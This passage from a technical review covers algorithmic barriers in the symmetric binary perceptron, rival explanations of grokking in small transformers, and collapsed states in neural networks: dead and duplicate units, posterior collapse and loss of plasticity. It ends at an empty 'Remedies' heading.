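*Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues, 2022) attributes the failure of algorithms to the distances between solutions. A problem has the overlap gap property if no two solutions are an intermediate distance apart. This property applies to all solutions, including the rare clustered ones, which are not isolated.

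With κ = 1 and α = 1.75, for example, the expected number of pairs of solutions that differ in about 0.2% to 8% of their weights is almost zero. Such a gap obstructs stable algorithms. If the training data are replaced in many tiny steps until nothing of the original remains, a stable algorithm's output changes only slightly at each step. The first and last outputs solve unrelated problems, so they should differ in about half their weights. At some step, the output must therefore differ from the first one in about 5% of the weights. If the gap also applies to pairs that solve different versions of the data, these two outputs cannot both be solutions, so the algorithm must have failed at some step.

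A gap can also concern groups of three or more solutions, which often extends the argument to lower densities. For κ = 1, Gamarnik and colleagues proved the following:

| Constraints per weight | What happens from this density upwards |
|---|---|
| 1.667 | No three solutions lie at certain nearly equal distances from one another. |
| 1.71 | No two solutions lie at certain intermediate distances. |
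| 1.77 | No online algorithm succeeds with probability clearly above one half. |
| 1.816 | No solutions exist. |

An online algorithm sets the weights one at a time, using only the inputs that correspond to the current weight and to the weights already set.

Their theorem on stable algorithms applies only when κ is small. The proof uses larger groups of solutions and shows that, from a density of 10κ² log₂(1/κ), no stable algorithm can find solutions with only a tiny failure rate, however long it runs. The best known algorithm, by Bansal and Spencer, works up to a density of a constant times κ². These two limits differ only by a constant factor and a logarithmic one, but the capacity is much higher, at about 1/log₂(1/κ). If κ = 0.01 is small enough for the theorem, it rules out such stable algorithms from a density of 0.0066, although solutions exist up to 0.14.

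Gamarnik and colleagues conjecture that the gap for large groups of solutions marks the limit of all fast algorithms. For larger κ, the proven gaps may start well above that limit. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) notes a significant distance between the overlap gap results for the symmetric version and the algorithmic threshold of about 1.58 predicted from local entropy.

Some problems with an overlap gap can still be solved quickly. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, proved that finding the shortest path between two points in certain random networks is one such problem. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) mentions another, XOR-SAT. Its solutions can be far apart, but its constraints are linear equations, so Gaussian elimination solves it quickly.

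The strongest evidence that the symmetric perceptron is hard for every fast algorithm comes from *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025), which proved nearly tight limits on all polynomial-time algorithms, stable or not. The proof assumes, as computer scientists believe, that no such algorithm can approximate the shortest vector in every lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions).

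## Grokking and the dispute over the memorising state

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic. The network soon answered nearly every training example correctly, but its accuracy on unseen examples stayed very low. After much more training, test accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. The researchers called this delayed rise grokking.

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 67, 40 + 50 equals 23, because 90 divided by 67 leaves a remainder of 23. The full table has 67 × 67 = 4,489 entries, and experimenters often train a network on half of them and test it on the rest. A network that learns the rule gets both halves right. A network can also fit the training half by memorising about 2,200 separate answers, but its accuracy on the test half will then be near chance, which is 1.5%.

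The memorising network has almost the lowest possible training loss, so it is not in a bad local minimum of that loss. It is suboptimal because it performs worse than it could on unseen data and does not behave as intended. Most of these experiments also use weight decay, and the memorising network's penalised loss may be well above the minimum. Researchers disagree about what keeps the network in this state. Some propose a barrier, which Ersoy and Wiesner think the network eventually crosses because of SGD noise. Others propose a glassy state, or a gentle slope that takes a long time to descend.

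### Drift along the zero-loss solutions

The gentle slope is the simplest of these explanations. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, study gradient descent with very small steps, no noise and weak weight decay:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss and λ the strength of weight decay. They prove that for very small λ, training has two phases. At first the weights move almost as they would without weight decay, and reach a connected set of solutions where the gradient of F is zero. In overparameterised networks, these solutions usually have zero loss. Over a much longer time, of order 1/λ, the weights then drift along this set in the direction that reduces the sum of their squares fastest.

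An example with two weights shows how such a drift can produce a sudden rise in accuracy. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct rule is to output x₁, and the only training example is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Training brings w₁ close to 1 within a few units of time, but the example contains no information about w₂, so only weight decay changes it. If w₂ starts at 5, it shrinks as 5e^(−λt). On test inputs with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = ±1, the error is about the size of w₂. If an answer counts as correct when it is within 0.5 of the target, all test answers are wrong until w₂ falls to 0.5, and then all are right. With λ = 0.001, this happens at about t = 2,300. Halving λ doubles the delay. The penalised loss falls throughout, so the weights never cross a barrier.

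Boursier and colleagues found the same two phases in a matrix completion task. The network had to fill in a 20 × 20 table of rank 3 from half its entries, with λ = 0.001. It fitted the visible entries by about t = 1, but with a rank that was too high. The surplus components started to shrink at about t = 100, and by t = 10,000 the network had recovered the whole table. The rank fell without SGD noise, unlike in the rank-reducing jumps that Wang and Jacot studied. A ReLU network with 100 hidden units similarly fitted 10 points by t = 1 with a curve that predicted other points poorly, and had found a much simpler curve by about t = 100,000.

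The theorem describes only where the weights go. It does not guarantee that networks with smaller weights predict unseen data better, although they often do. It also requires a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and assumes that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. This second condition excludes the usual transformer experiments, because their cross-entropy loss would make the weights grow without limit. The explanation may still hold for those experiments.

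Networks can also grok without weight decay in classification tasks, although later and less sharply. Boursier and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent's own tendency to favour certain solutions. As far as they know, grokking in regression requires weight decay. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) and *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) also describe grokking as the network reaching a solution with small weights.

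### Two free-energy minima

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) start by asking instead which states a network would occupy at thermal equilibrium, after training with uniform artificial noise and weight decay for as long as necessary.

In Rubin and colleagues' first model, a student network learns from a teacher whose output depends on a single direction in the input, with a linear part and a smaller cubic part. For each hidden unit, they calculate the probability that its incoming weights have a given overlap Φ with the teacher's direction. The negative logarithm of that probability acts as a free energy.

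With little data or much noise, the free energy has a single lowest point at Φ = 0, and the units hardly respond to the cubic part. At a critical value of

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN),

minima near Φ = ±1 become equally low. Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden units, σ² the noise strength and σₐ² the scale of the output weights. Doubling the data has the same effect on u as halving σ². In a first-order phase transition, such as water boiling, two separate minima exchange places as the lowest one in this way.

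The critical value in Rubin and colleagues' example is about 30.2, which puts the transition at σ² = 0.18 for 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 hidden units. They trained ensembles of 200 networks and found a change near that value. The change became sharper as they scaled the system up.

Some units switch before others. As they align with the teacher, the remaining error falls, which reduces the benefit of aligning the rest. The two minima therefore stay equally low over a range of conditions, with some units in each, much as liquid and vapour coexist in a closed container. For modular addition with a modulus of 401, the equations predict this mixed phase between σ² = 0.227 and 0.175. Within it, the error falls gradually by about 30%.

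Two features of the theory limit how far it applies to the original experiment. First, the calculation replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance, so the state before the transition is only a stand-in for memorisation. They also report networks with finite datasets that do show a gap. Second, the theory covers changes in the noise, the amount of data and the width, but not in the training time. The free energy of each unit is proportional to the input dimension d, so any barrier between the minima grows with d. However, the theory does not give the time a network takes to cross that barrier, or show that ordinary training has to cross it.

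### Measuring the volume of weight space

A free-energy barrier can exist without a rise in the loss. Suppose a narrow passage connects two wide regions, all at the same loss. Noise seldom carries the weights into the passage, so they stay in one region for a long time. If the passage has a thousandth of the volume of either region, its free energy at temperature T is higher than theirs by T ln 1000, or about 6.9T.

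Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for such a bottleneck in a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67. They estimated the entropy

S = ln V,

where V is the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy. An entropy barrier would appear as a dip: at the same low training loss, intermediate accuracies would occupy less volume than both low and high ones.

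Simply drawing random weights would not work, because almost all random networks have a high loss. Zhang and colleagues instead used a method called Wang–Landau molecular dynamics:

1. Divide the possible combinations of training loss and test accuracy into bins, and start with a rough estimate of the entropy in each.
2. Treat the weights as moving particles, with friction and random kicks, and push them towards bins with lower estimated entropy.
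3. Raise the estimate for the current bin a little at every step, so that the weights tend to move on to less visited bins.
4. Make these increases smaller over time. Once the weights visit all bins about equally often, the estimates match the true entropies up to a constant.

The pushes need a gradient, but test accuracy changes in steps, so the researchers used a smoothed version of it. They also confined the weights to a bounded region to keep the volume finite. For addition, sampling took 60 million updates, or about 6,000 hours of GPU time.

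They tested the formulas x + y, x² + y and x³ + xy² + y. Ordinary training with the AdamW optimiser produced grokking on the first two and never learned the third. On the first two, they found no dip in entropy between memorising and generalising networks. At a given low training loss, the networks occupying the largest volume predicted unseen entries well, and far better than those AdamW reached. On the third formula, even the networks with the largest volume failed to generalise.

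Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition, and compare it to a glass. In their analogy, fast training is like rapid cooling, which leaves the network in an uncommon memorising state, and grokking is like slow relaxation towards equilibrium. They support this with an experiment that fixed the L2 norm of the weights at 30. This largely removed grokking, and AdamW then followed a path close to the equilibrium curve.

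These results show that the memorising network is far from equilibrium, but many slow processes start far from equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues did not test for ageing or caging and left that comparison with glasses to future work. The ageing that Chan and colleagues later reported in a similar transformer is also consistent with slow drift.

### What the entropy map could miss

Test accuracy may be the wrong coordinate for finding a barrier of the kind Rubin and colleagues describe. In a toy model with 100 hidden units, each unit has two valleys separated by a high barrier, and accuracy depends on how many units have reached the better valley. There is one arrangement with no units in the better valley, 100 with one, and about 10²⁹ with 50. If the better valley is ten times as wide as the other, the total volume keeps growing until about 91 units have crossed. A plot of volume against accuracy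 would show no dip up to that point, even though each of those units had to cross a barrier.

The other argument against a first-order transition is that accuracy changes continuously with training loss along the equilibrium curve. But loss corresponds to energy, and a first-order transition need not produce a jump as energy varies. When ice absorbs heat at its melting point, for example, the share of water rises continuously from zero to one. The jump appears when one varies the temperature instead. In Rubin and colleagues' theory, too, the error falls gradually in the mixed phase.

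The map also leaves out weight decay, which AdamW applied in the grokking runs. It counts all weights within the bounds equally, whereas weight decay favours small weights and so changes the landscape that training follows. The results therefore rule out a bottleneck only in the two quantities that Zhang and colleagues measured, and only for training loss, so other barriers in weight space could still exist.

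Zhang and colleagues suggest that their conclusions differ from those of Rubin's team because the two groups used different architectures and data. That is plausible, but the choice of coordinate could produce the same disagreement even in a single network.

### The WanD optimiser

If grokking happens because fast training misses the largest regions of good solutions, an optimiser that favours large regions should prevent it. Zhang and colleagues built such an optimiser, WanD, from their sampling method. WanD estimates entropy as a function of training loss alone, so it needs no test data, and it adds friction and random kicks to the motion of the weights.

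On modular addition, WanD reached almost perfect test accuracy after about 2,000 steps and largely removed the gap between training and test accuracy. AdamW also generalised after about 2,000 steps, so WanD must have closed the gap mainly by fitting the training data later. WanD took about 50 seconds per thousand steps, compared with 72 for AdamW.

In a further test on x² + y, WanD generalised almost three times as fast as AdamW. However, this version mixed WanD's updates with AdamW's in proportions that depended on the current test accuracy. This gave it information that ordinary training lacks, so the comparison is not a fair measure of speed.

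During the modular addition run, the size of the weights grew to about 175, far above the value of 30 that prevented grokking under AdamW. A network can therefore generalise with large weights, which contradicts theories in which grokking depends entirely on the weights reaching a suitable size. The result is consistent with the account of Boursier and colleagues, who describe how weight decay moves a network towards smaller weights but do not claim that every solution with large weights generalises poorly.

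Zhang and colleagues call WanD a proof of concept. They found it sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalisation. Their study covers only one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic. They leave open how the proposed glassy behaviour interacts with weight decay and similar methods.

### Transition or smooth crossover

A change that looks abrupt in one network might be a true phase transition or a smooth crossover. Only a phase transition sharpens without limit as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to two-layer transformers. They used the modulus p as the system size and varied f, the fraction of the table used for training.

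They argue that test accuracy does not capture the network's internal organisation, and replace it with

m = ln(variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all the others),

calculated from the network's hidden activity on unseen examples. If five directions hold 90% of the variance, m is 2.2; at 99%, it is 4.6. High values mean that a few patterns dominate the activity.

Bi and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starting weights for each combination of p and f. They first used 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251, then looked more closely at the transition with six moduli up to 397. The rise in m became steeper at larger moduli. They also calculated

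U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets denote averages over the 50 networks. At a true transition, curves of U against f for different sizes should cross near the same point. They crossed at about f = 0.39 in the first set and 0.418 in the second, and the spread of the crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019.

The third check examined the variation in m between networks, which peaks near the transition. At a true transition, this peak keeps growing with p. A power law fitted the peaks better than a curve that levels off, with differences in the Akaike information criterion of 11.4 in the first set and 16.8 in the second. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence.

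The result counts against one form of smooth crossover, but Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every alternative. Their levelling-off curve, a constant times 1 − e^(−bp), rises fastest at the start, so it would also fit poorly if the peak grew slowly at first, then faster, and levelled off only beyond p = 397. Such growth remains possible because the largest modulus is less than eight times the smallest.

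Whether the transition is first-order remains open. At the two largest moduli, the minimum of U became negative, as often happens in a first-order transition. But such a transition should also produce two distinct groups of networks near the critical fraction, and Bi and colleagues found only one.

They consider the results easier to explain by a transition than by general glassy slowness. However, they measured the networks late in training, in runs of at most 40,000 steps, and did not measure the delay before generalisation. If the delay grows steeply as f falls, some networks below the apparent boundary may have needed more time. A real transition in f would also be compatible with slow drift, because the amount of data could determine whether the network can reach a generalising solution and weight decay could determine how long it takes to reach it.

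### Curvature before generalisation

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) interprets grokking as escape from a metastable regime. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97. The networks learned four of these after a delay and never learned the other two.

Xu measured curvature by taking one gradient step on a batch A and then one on a batch B, and comparing the result with that of taking the steps in the opposite order. If the slopes were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference, so the distance between the two results, divided by the product of the step lengths, indicates how curved the loss is.

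In all 12 grokking runs at a learning rate of 0.001, this measure began to rise steeply 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. It grew more than 500-fold in these runs, but no more than 47-fold on the two operations that the networks never learned. A single direction accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance in the movement of the attention layers' weights. Shortly before generalisation, the two strongest components of certain attention matrices became almost equal, and then one came to dominate.

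Almost all of the curvature that Xu describes as a barrier between memorisation and generalisation is perpendicular to the path. Steep curvature to the sides does not block movement along the path, as in the channels that Martinelli and colleagues found. The right angle itself is weak evidence, because in 290,000 dimensions almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a given few. Xu therefore compared the result with random directions and found some additional structure, but did not report a barrier height.

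Xu's interventions do not establish a barrier either. With kicks along the measured curvature directions, 50 to 500 times as long as an ordinary gradient step, all 27 runs still generalised at about 3,200 steps, no sooner than without the kicks. Restricting the gradient to the 16 main directions of the earlier path prevented grokking, but so did restricting it to 16 random directions. A partial restriction caused a clear delay only when it used the main directions. This shows that grokking requires movement outside the earlier path, but both drift and escape involve such movement.

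The timing of the runs is more informative. Weight decay in AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step, so on its own it would reduce the weights by a factor of e in 1/(ηλ) steps. The table compares this time with the grokking delay in Xu's experiments.

| Task | Learning rate η | Weight decay λ | 1/(ηλ), steps | Steps to 90% test accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, standard settings | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,900 | 2.9 |
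| Addition, slow settings | 0.00005 | 0.1 | 200,000 | 570,000 | 2.9 |
| Mean of four operations, lowest rate | 0.00003 | 1 | 33,000 | 136,000 | 4.1 |
| Mean of four operations, highest rate | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |

The delay varies almost 3,000-fold, while the ratio stays between 2 and about 4. Drift under weight decay would produce this pattern. Escape over a fixed barrier would depend far more strongly on the learning rate, because the effective temperature is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Even if the barrier were only 0.1 times the effective temperature at the highest learning rate, it would be about 33 times the effective temperature at the lowest. That would lengthen the wait by a factor of more than 10¹⁴, in addition to the slowdown from smaller steps.

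The table does not prove that weight decay sets the delay. Any smooth downhill motion takes about 1/η steps, so the rows with the same weight decay are evidence against a noise-driven escape but do not distinguish drift from other smooth motion. The comparison between the two addition settings is more specific because λ also changes tenfold, but it includes only two slow runs, which also used an extra layer and a different AdamW setting. Xu's runs without weight decay give further support, since only one of 12 generalised, at step 41,700, although the curvature grew in much the same way.

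### Real conflicts and different networks

The five studies differ in more than their conclusions:

| Study | Network | Training noise | Main quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | Two-layer networks without attention | Uniform artificial noise | Overlap of each hidden unit with the teacher, at equilibrium |
| Zhang and colleagues | One-layer transformer | None in the AdamW runs | Volume of weight space by training loss and test accuracy |
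| Boursier and colleagues | Smooth models in theory; matrix completion and a small ReLU network in experiments | None | Path and size of the weights |
| Bi and colleagues | Two-layer transformers | Batches of 512 | Concentration of hidden activity late in training |
| Xu | Two-layer transformers | Batches of 512 | Curvature and path of the weights during training |

The clearest conflict concerns noise. Zhang and colleagues' AdamW runs grokked even though they used the full training set at every step and so had no sampling noise. Noise-driven escape therefore cannot be a general explanation of grokking. A small reservation is that optimisers like AdamW can become unstable and make the weights jump a long way without sampling noise, which Thilak and colleagues named the slingshot mechanism in 2022. Such a jump might carry the weights over a barrier.

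Rubin and colleagues' account conflicts less directly with the others. They calculate which states are most probable at equilibrium, and their result could be correct even if a typical training run follows a path with no barrier. Boursier and colleagues describe that path but not the equilibrium of a noisy network.

Zhang and colleagues agree with Boursier and colleagues that the network does not have to cross a barrier. They attribute the delay partly to the tiny gradients at low training loss, which is close to explaining it as slow drift. The two groups still disagree about what moves the weights once the gradients are tiny. Boursier and colleagues attribute this motion to weight decay, so turning weight decay off just after the network has fitted the data should almost stop it, whereas the motion should continue if the network is relaxing like a glass.

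Drift under weight decay is currently the best-supported explanation of grokking in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, because it explains both the timing in Xu's runs and why grokking occurs even without sampling noise. The support is indirect, since the theorem does not cover cross-entropy classification.

### An experiment that could decide

The most direct test for a barrier would be to save a network's weights at many points between fitting the data and generalising, then train 50 copies from each point with different random batches. The fraction of copies that generalise before returning to the region around the first saved memorising state would estimate a probability that physicists call the committor. This test would not depend on test accuracy or any other single coordinate to reveal a barrier.

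If a barrier separates the memorising and generalising states, almost all copies started from the early points will return to the memorising state, while about half of those started from the top of the barrier will go on to generalise. Copies trained without noise from points before the top will never generalise. If the network is drifting, almost all copies from every point will generalise, with or without noise, and halving the weight decay will roughly double the time they need. Training further copies without weight decay would distinguish drift from glassy relaxation.

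To find out whether Rubin and colleagues disagree with Zhang's team, researchers would need to run the same test on one of Rubin and colleagues' two-layer networks. They would also need to repeat the volume measurement on that network, with weight decay included, once by test accuracy and once by the overlap of each hidden unit with the teacher. If the volume dipped only when measured by overlap, the network would have a barrier that test accuracy does not reveal. If copies returned to the memorising state in the two-layer network but not in the transformer, each group would be right about its own system.

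## Collapsed states: dead units and lost capacity

In a collapsed state, part of the network no longer receives useful gradients because some units output zero for every input or have become copies of one another. The other units may continue to learn, so the problem often doesn't show in the loss curve. A network that has memorised its training data, by contrast, still receives gradients that can move it towards a better solution.

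### Dead units

A network with a single ReLU unit, whose output is a·max(0, wx + b), has to output 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. The parameters w = −1, b = 2 and a = 1 achieve this exactly.

Suppose training starts at w = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, and the first batch contains only the example at x = 2. The output is 2 instead of 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients are 4 for w, 2 for b and 4 for a, so one step with a learning rate of 0.5 takes all three to −1. The sum wx + b is now −2 at x = 1 and −3 at x = 2, so the unit outputs zero for both examples.

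The ReLU function has zero slope for negative sums, so the gradients for w and b are zero. The gradient for a is also zero because the unit outputs zero. This holds on every batch, although the output at x = 1 is still wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, the unit would have stayed active on both examples.

This is a bad local minimum, and the loss is flat around it. With w fixed, b would have to rise by more than 2 before the loss changed. Weight decay does not help, because it shrinks w and b by the same factor, which leaves the sign of wx + b unchanged.

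A unit that is inactive on one batch may still respond to the next. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small model where this happens and notes that ReLU units rarely stay dead for a whole training run. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In layers without shortcut connections, units generally ended up active on fewer than half of the inputs, and activity tended to fall towards the output layer. According to their analysis, units can start dying however the weights are initialised. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) proposes starting weights that prevent neuron death, but a step as large as the one in the example can still occur later in training.

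### Duplicate units

Two units in the same layer are duplicates if they have equal incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. Such units receive identical gradients, so training keeps them equal.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove that units can remain duplicates even if their individual weights differ. Suppose two units both output h. The first connects to two units in the next layer with weights 0.3 and 0.7, and the second connects to the same two with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Both units in the next layer then receive a total of h. If they also have the same error signal δ, all four weights have the gradient hδ and change by the same amount, so the two units in the next layer continue to receive equal totals and produce equal outputs.

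The result also holds for momentum and Adam, provided the optimiser starts afresh when the units become duplicates. Joudaki and colleagues tested it by training a network, widening it with copies of its units and continuing to train. The copies stayed together under both SGD and Adam.

Training can reach a dead unit more easily than an exact duplicate. In the one-unit example, any weights for which w + b and 2w + b are both negative give a dead unit, so a single step can land there. Exact duplicates need exactly equal weights, which random initialization never produces. Duplicates therefore matter in ordinary training only if nearly identical units become more alike. In Saad and Solla's symmetric phase, such units slowly separate because the average loss pushes them apart, but SGD noise can make them more alike instead.

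### How noise draws training in

Suppose the weights are a small distance from a collapsed state, and each step multiplies that distance by 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. The mean distance grows by 5% a step. But a typical run has about equal numbers of increases and decreases, and each pair multiplies the distance by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. After 100 steps, the mean distance is about 130 times the starting distance, while the median is about 0.00001 times it. Only about 3% of runs end farther away than they began, but some end so far away that they dominate the mean.

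SGD can behave this way near a collapsed state because its noise vanishes there. For example, no batch produces a gradient that separates two identical units, and when the units are nearly identical, the part of the gradient that changes the distance between them is proportional to that distance. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. At η = 0.1, the factors 1.6 and 0.5 correspond to curvatures of −6 and 5. The average curvature is −0.5, so gradient descent on the full training set would move away from the collapsed state.

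Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that, for a single direction, SGD approaches such a state exactly when the average of ln|1 − ηh| is negative. In the example, this happens at learning rates between about 0.033 and 0.275. Below that range, typical runs escape because the average slope outweighs the noise. Above it, the steps are so long that the weights become unstable. Larger batches also help runs escape, because they average out the differences in curvature. With batches of four examples, typical runs escape even at η = 0.1.

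The collapsed state in this example is a maximum of the average loss along the direction of escape. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, had already constructed problems in which SGD ends at a maximum. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, show the same effect in the two-valley loss (u² − 1)²/4 with noise of strength ζu. If ζ is greater than √2, the weight converges to u = 0, the top of the hump between the valleys, whereas noise of uniform strength would push it off again.

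Chen and colleagues then looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative with fewer symmetries. In several layers, they found large groups of units with nearly identical incoming weights, and units in the same group also had similar outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units, as the theory predicts. The effect of batch size was more complicated, and a theory based only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size does not explain it.

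Ziyin and colleagues found similar behaviour in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random. They also note that most networks start close to a collapsed state because their initial weights are small. This might explain why the learning rate has to be raised gradually at the start of transformer training. Wang and Jacot studied a related effect, one-way jumps in rank, in which weight decay prevents the network from jumping back.

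### Posterior collapse

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress data, such as images, into a small set of latent variables. An encoder network maps each image to a probability distribution over these variables, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from values drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the distribution for differing from a fixed one, called the prior. In posterior collapse, the distribution of a latent variable stays at the prior for every image. The variable then carries no information about the image, and the decoder does not use it.

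Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, proved that in a linear VAE the penalty adds no local optima to those of the data likelihood. The decoder's assumption that the data contain random noise of variance σ² can cause collapse by itself, although most researchers had blamed the penalty.

Suppose a latent variable could represent a direction in which the data have variance λ, and the assumed noise variance σ² is fixed. If λ is greater than σ², the collapsed state is a saddle point, and training brings the variable into use. If λ is smaller, the collapsed state is stable. It is also the true optimum for that σ², because the assumed noise exceeds the variation the variable could explain.

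The same state can be suboptimal when training can adjust σ². Consider data with variances of 4 and 1 in two directions, and a model with one latent variable. With σ² fixed at 5, the best model leaves the latent variable unused. If training also adjusts σ², its best value while the latent variable is unused is the average variance, 2.5. This is below the variance of 4 in the stronger direction, so the collapsed state is a saddle. The latent variable comes to represent that direction, and σ² settles at 1. If the data had further directions, all with variance 1, a second latent variable would have no variance beyond σ² to represent, and leaving it unused would be optimal even with an adjustable σ².

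Lucas and colleagues also trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent variables on MNIST. They counted a variable as collapsed if its distribution was almost identical to the prior for at least 99% of images. In the table, a higher (less negative) training score is better.

| Starting σ² | Collapsed, σ² fixed | Collapsed, σ² learned | Training score, σ² learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.88% | 73.75% | −1022.2 |
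| 1 | 27.38% | 47.88% | −1011.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.25% | 29.25% | −1025.4 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23.00% | −1030.6 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27.00% | −1038.7 |

Some of this collapse was clearly harmful. Networks trained with σ² fixed at 10 scored poorly, and they still scored well below those trained at σ² = 1 even after the researchers tuned σ² for each trained network. When σ² was learned during training, its starting value still affected the result, which the linear theory does not predict.

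However, the networks with the best average score left almost half of their latent variables unused, so the number of collapsed variables does not measure how far a VAE is from its optimum. Designers who want every variable to represent something may still consider such a network a failure.

A common remedy is to start with no penalty and increase it gradually, but Lucas and colleagues found that the variables typically collapsed again once the penalty reached full strength.

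### Loss of plasticity

A collapsed state may do little harm on the current task but make the next one harder to learn. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. It differs from forgetting, in which a network performs worse on old tasks.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether a network loses its ability to learn over a long sequence of tasks made from ImageNet photographs. Each task was to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except in its output layer. Test accuracy was as high as 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it had fallen close to or below that of a linear network at every learning rate shown. The tasks were equally difficult on average, so the decline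 reflects a loss of ability to learn.

In a second experiment, they trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and added five classes at a time. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first but became a disadvantage after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, the network that had learned them in stages was 5% less accurate.

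To look for causes, Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels rearranged in a different way. Performance fell as three other measures changed:

- Up to 25% of the units died at a learning rate of 0.01. Pixel values are never negative, so a first-layer unit whose weights and bias are all negative cannot revive on any later version.
- The average size of the weights grew, which can slow gradient descent by making the loss much steeper in some directions than in others.
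- The effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in a layer's activity, decreased.

These measures do not fully explain the decline. With dropout, all three stayed about the same, but the network lost plasticity faster.

**Gradual change.** Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, object that such experiments switch abruptly between tasks, whereas the real world usually changes gradually. They blended the inputs or labels of successive tasks, or mixed examples from the tasks in slowly changing proportions, and found much less loss of plasticity. They argue that an abrupt switch can leave the weights in a poor local minimum of the new loss, but that the weights can follow a good minimum as it moves if the change is gradual. Their proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around a minimum, which excludes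 networks with dead units, because their loss is flat in some directions.

Networks can also lose plasticity without abrupt switches. Dohare and colleagues found this in a small regression problem whose inputs changed slowly. They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk by trial and error. The floor's friction stayed constant, but the robot's changing behaviour kept altering its training data. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed.

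In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested transformers with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the weights that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

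The two smallest models learned Vietnamese less efficiently with every cycle after the first. The model with 83 million weights began to learn less efficiently only after the seventh cycle, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per weight. Larger models declined later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Plasticity also declined when the mixture of languages stayed constant. The changes were small, and the largest model's results had improved by more than 1.5% before they worsened. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also measured weight growth, inactive units and collapsed attention heads, but could not identify a single cause.

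### Why useful training can produce collapsed units

Joudaki and colleagues suggest that loss of plasticity can be a side effect of successful learning. Near the end of training, a classifier often represents all images of a class in almost the same way. This compression can improve performance on the current task, but it leaves fewer independent features for the next.

They support this with a theorem about how a nonlinear layer changes the correlations between units. Correlations between 0 and 1 shrink, which increases the effective rank, so the rank can stay constant only if every pair of units is either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated. Perfectly correlated units are effectively duplicates. They also argue that pressure to keep units different can push the units towards inputs where their slope is zero. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and does not describe gradient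 descent, so it does not prove that training produces these states.

Their experiments are consistent with this account. They trained four kinds of network on 40 successive tasks from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. As training accuracy fell, the share of dead or duplicate units rose, in proportions that depended on the architecture.

### Remedies

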